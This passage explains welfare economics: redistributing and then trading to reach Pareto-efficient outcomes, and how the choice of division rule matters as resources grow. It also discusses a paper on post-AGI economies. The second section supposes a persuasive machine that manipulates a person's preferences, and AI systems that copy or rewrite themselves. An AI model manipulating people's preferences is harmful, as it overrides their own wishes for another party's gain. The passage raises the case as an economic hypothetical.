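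### Redistributing first and trading afterwards

Once people have chosen an efficient outcome, they need a way to reach it. According to the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade at market prices. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, chiefly that preferences and production are convex. For preferences, this means roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. If the conditions hold, the government can decide how much wealth each person starts with and let trade determine who gets which stars.

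*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines whether this would still work alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), when machines might manipulate people's preferences or copy and rewrite themselves. Suppose a government transfers ten units to Ann. Before she spends them, a persuasive machine makes her crave Ben's songs, and she gives him all ten units for a recording. The trade is excellent by her new preferences, but it leaves her with nothing she wanted before. The government chose the transfer to suit her old preferences, and nobody paid for changing them.

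If Ben makes a thousand copies of himself after the transfers, the outcome the government was aiming for no longer covers everyone whose preferences count. An AI system's preferences might also vary between settings, so officials would need a stable rule for deciding which ones to use. And some people wouldn't give up the right to keep others from editing their minds for any amount of money, so a government would have to protect that right directly.

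Perrier proves that the standard argument for the theorem requires seven conditions: convexity or an adequate substitute, a settled answer to who counts, protection for rights that money can't replace, a stable choice among conflicting preferences, no manipulation between the transfers and the trading, rules for copying and self-modification, and a way to check the result. This doesn't prove that markets would fail without these conditions, since other methods might work. The last condition follows almost directly from Perrier's requirement that the government be able to verify its success. The paper is most useful as a list of what a government would have to arrange before relying on transfers and trade, and several of these items are themselves questions of fairness.

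### Which rules need less agreement as resources grow

If everyone's wants are satiable, growth can eventually make the choice of division rule unimportant. Suppose 10 units would satisfy Ann completely and 1,000 would satisfy Ben. Once they have 1,010 units between them, every Pareto-efficient division satisfies both, so they no longer need to compare their utilities or agree on how to weight them.

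With linear preferences, Ben would always want more. If we measure his satisfaction by his share of the total, some rules still give nearly the same result when the total is large. The last column of the table assumes that Ann and Ben would fight for everything if they couldn't agree.

| Total units | Largest sum on 0-to-1 scales: Ann, Ben | Highest minimum: each | Chance of winning a fight that secures Ann ten units under Nash's solution |
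|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 0.9 | 0.91 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1, 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1, 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.002% |

With a million units, it hardly matters whether Ann and Ben choose the largest sum on these scales or the highest minimum. Power also matters less, because Ann needs only a slight chance of winning to bargain for everything she wants. But if she has no chance, Ben gains nothing from a deal, and she gets nothing however many units there are. She also gets nothing if they choose the largest sum and Ben's scale is one point per unit. So even after growth, people still need to agree that a utility monster may not take everything, and someone still needs to enforce that agreement.

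When two people have linear preferences and incompatible plans, their shares still depend entirely on the rule. Suppose Cleo wants the resources as much as Ben does, for a purpose that is worthless to him. On equal 0-to-1 scales, every way of dividing what Ann leaves gives the same total utility. If Cleo's scale gives her 1 per cent more weight, maximizing the total gives her everything Ann leaves and Ben nothing. Nash's solution, starting from nothing, would give each of them half. The choice of rule affects 90 units out of 100, or 999,990 out of a million. With a million units, Ann's ten are such a small share that Ben and Cleo could set them aside before arguing about the rest.
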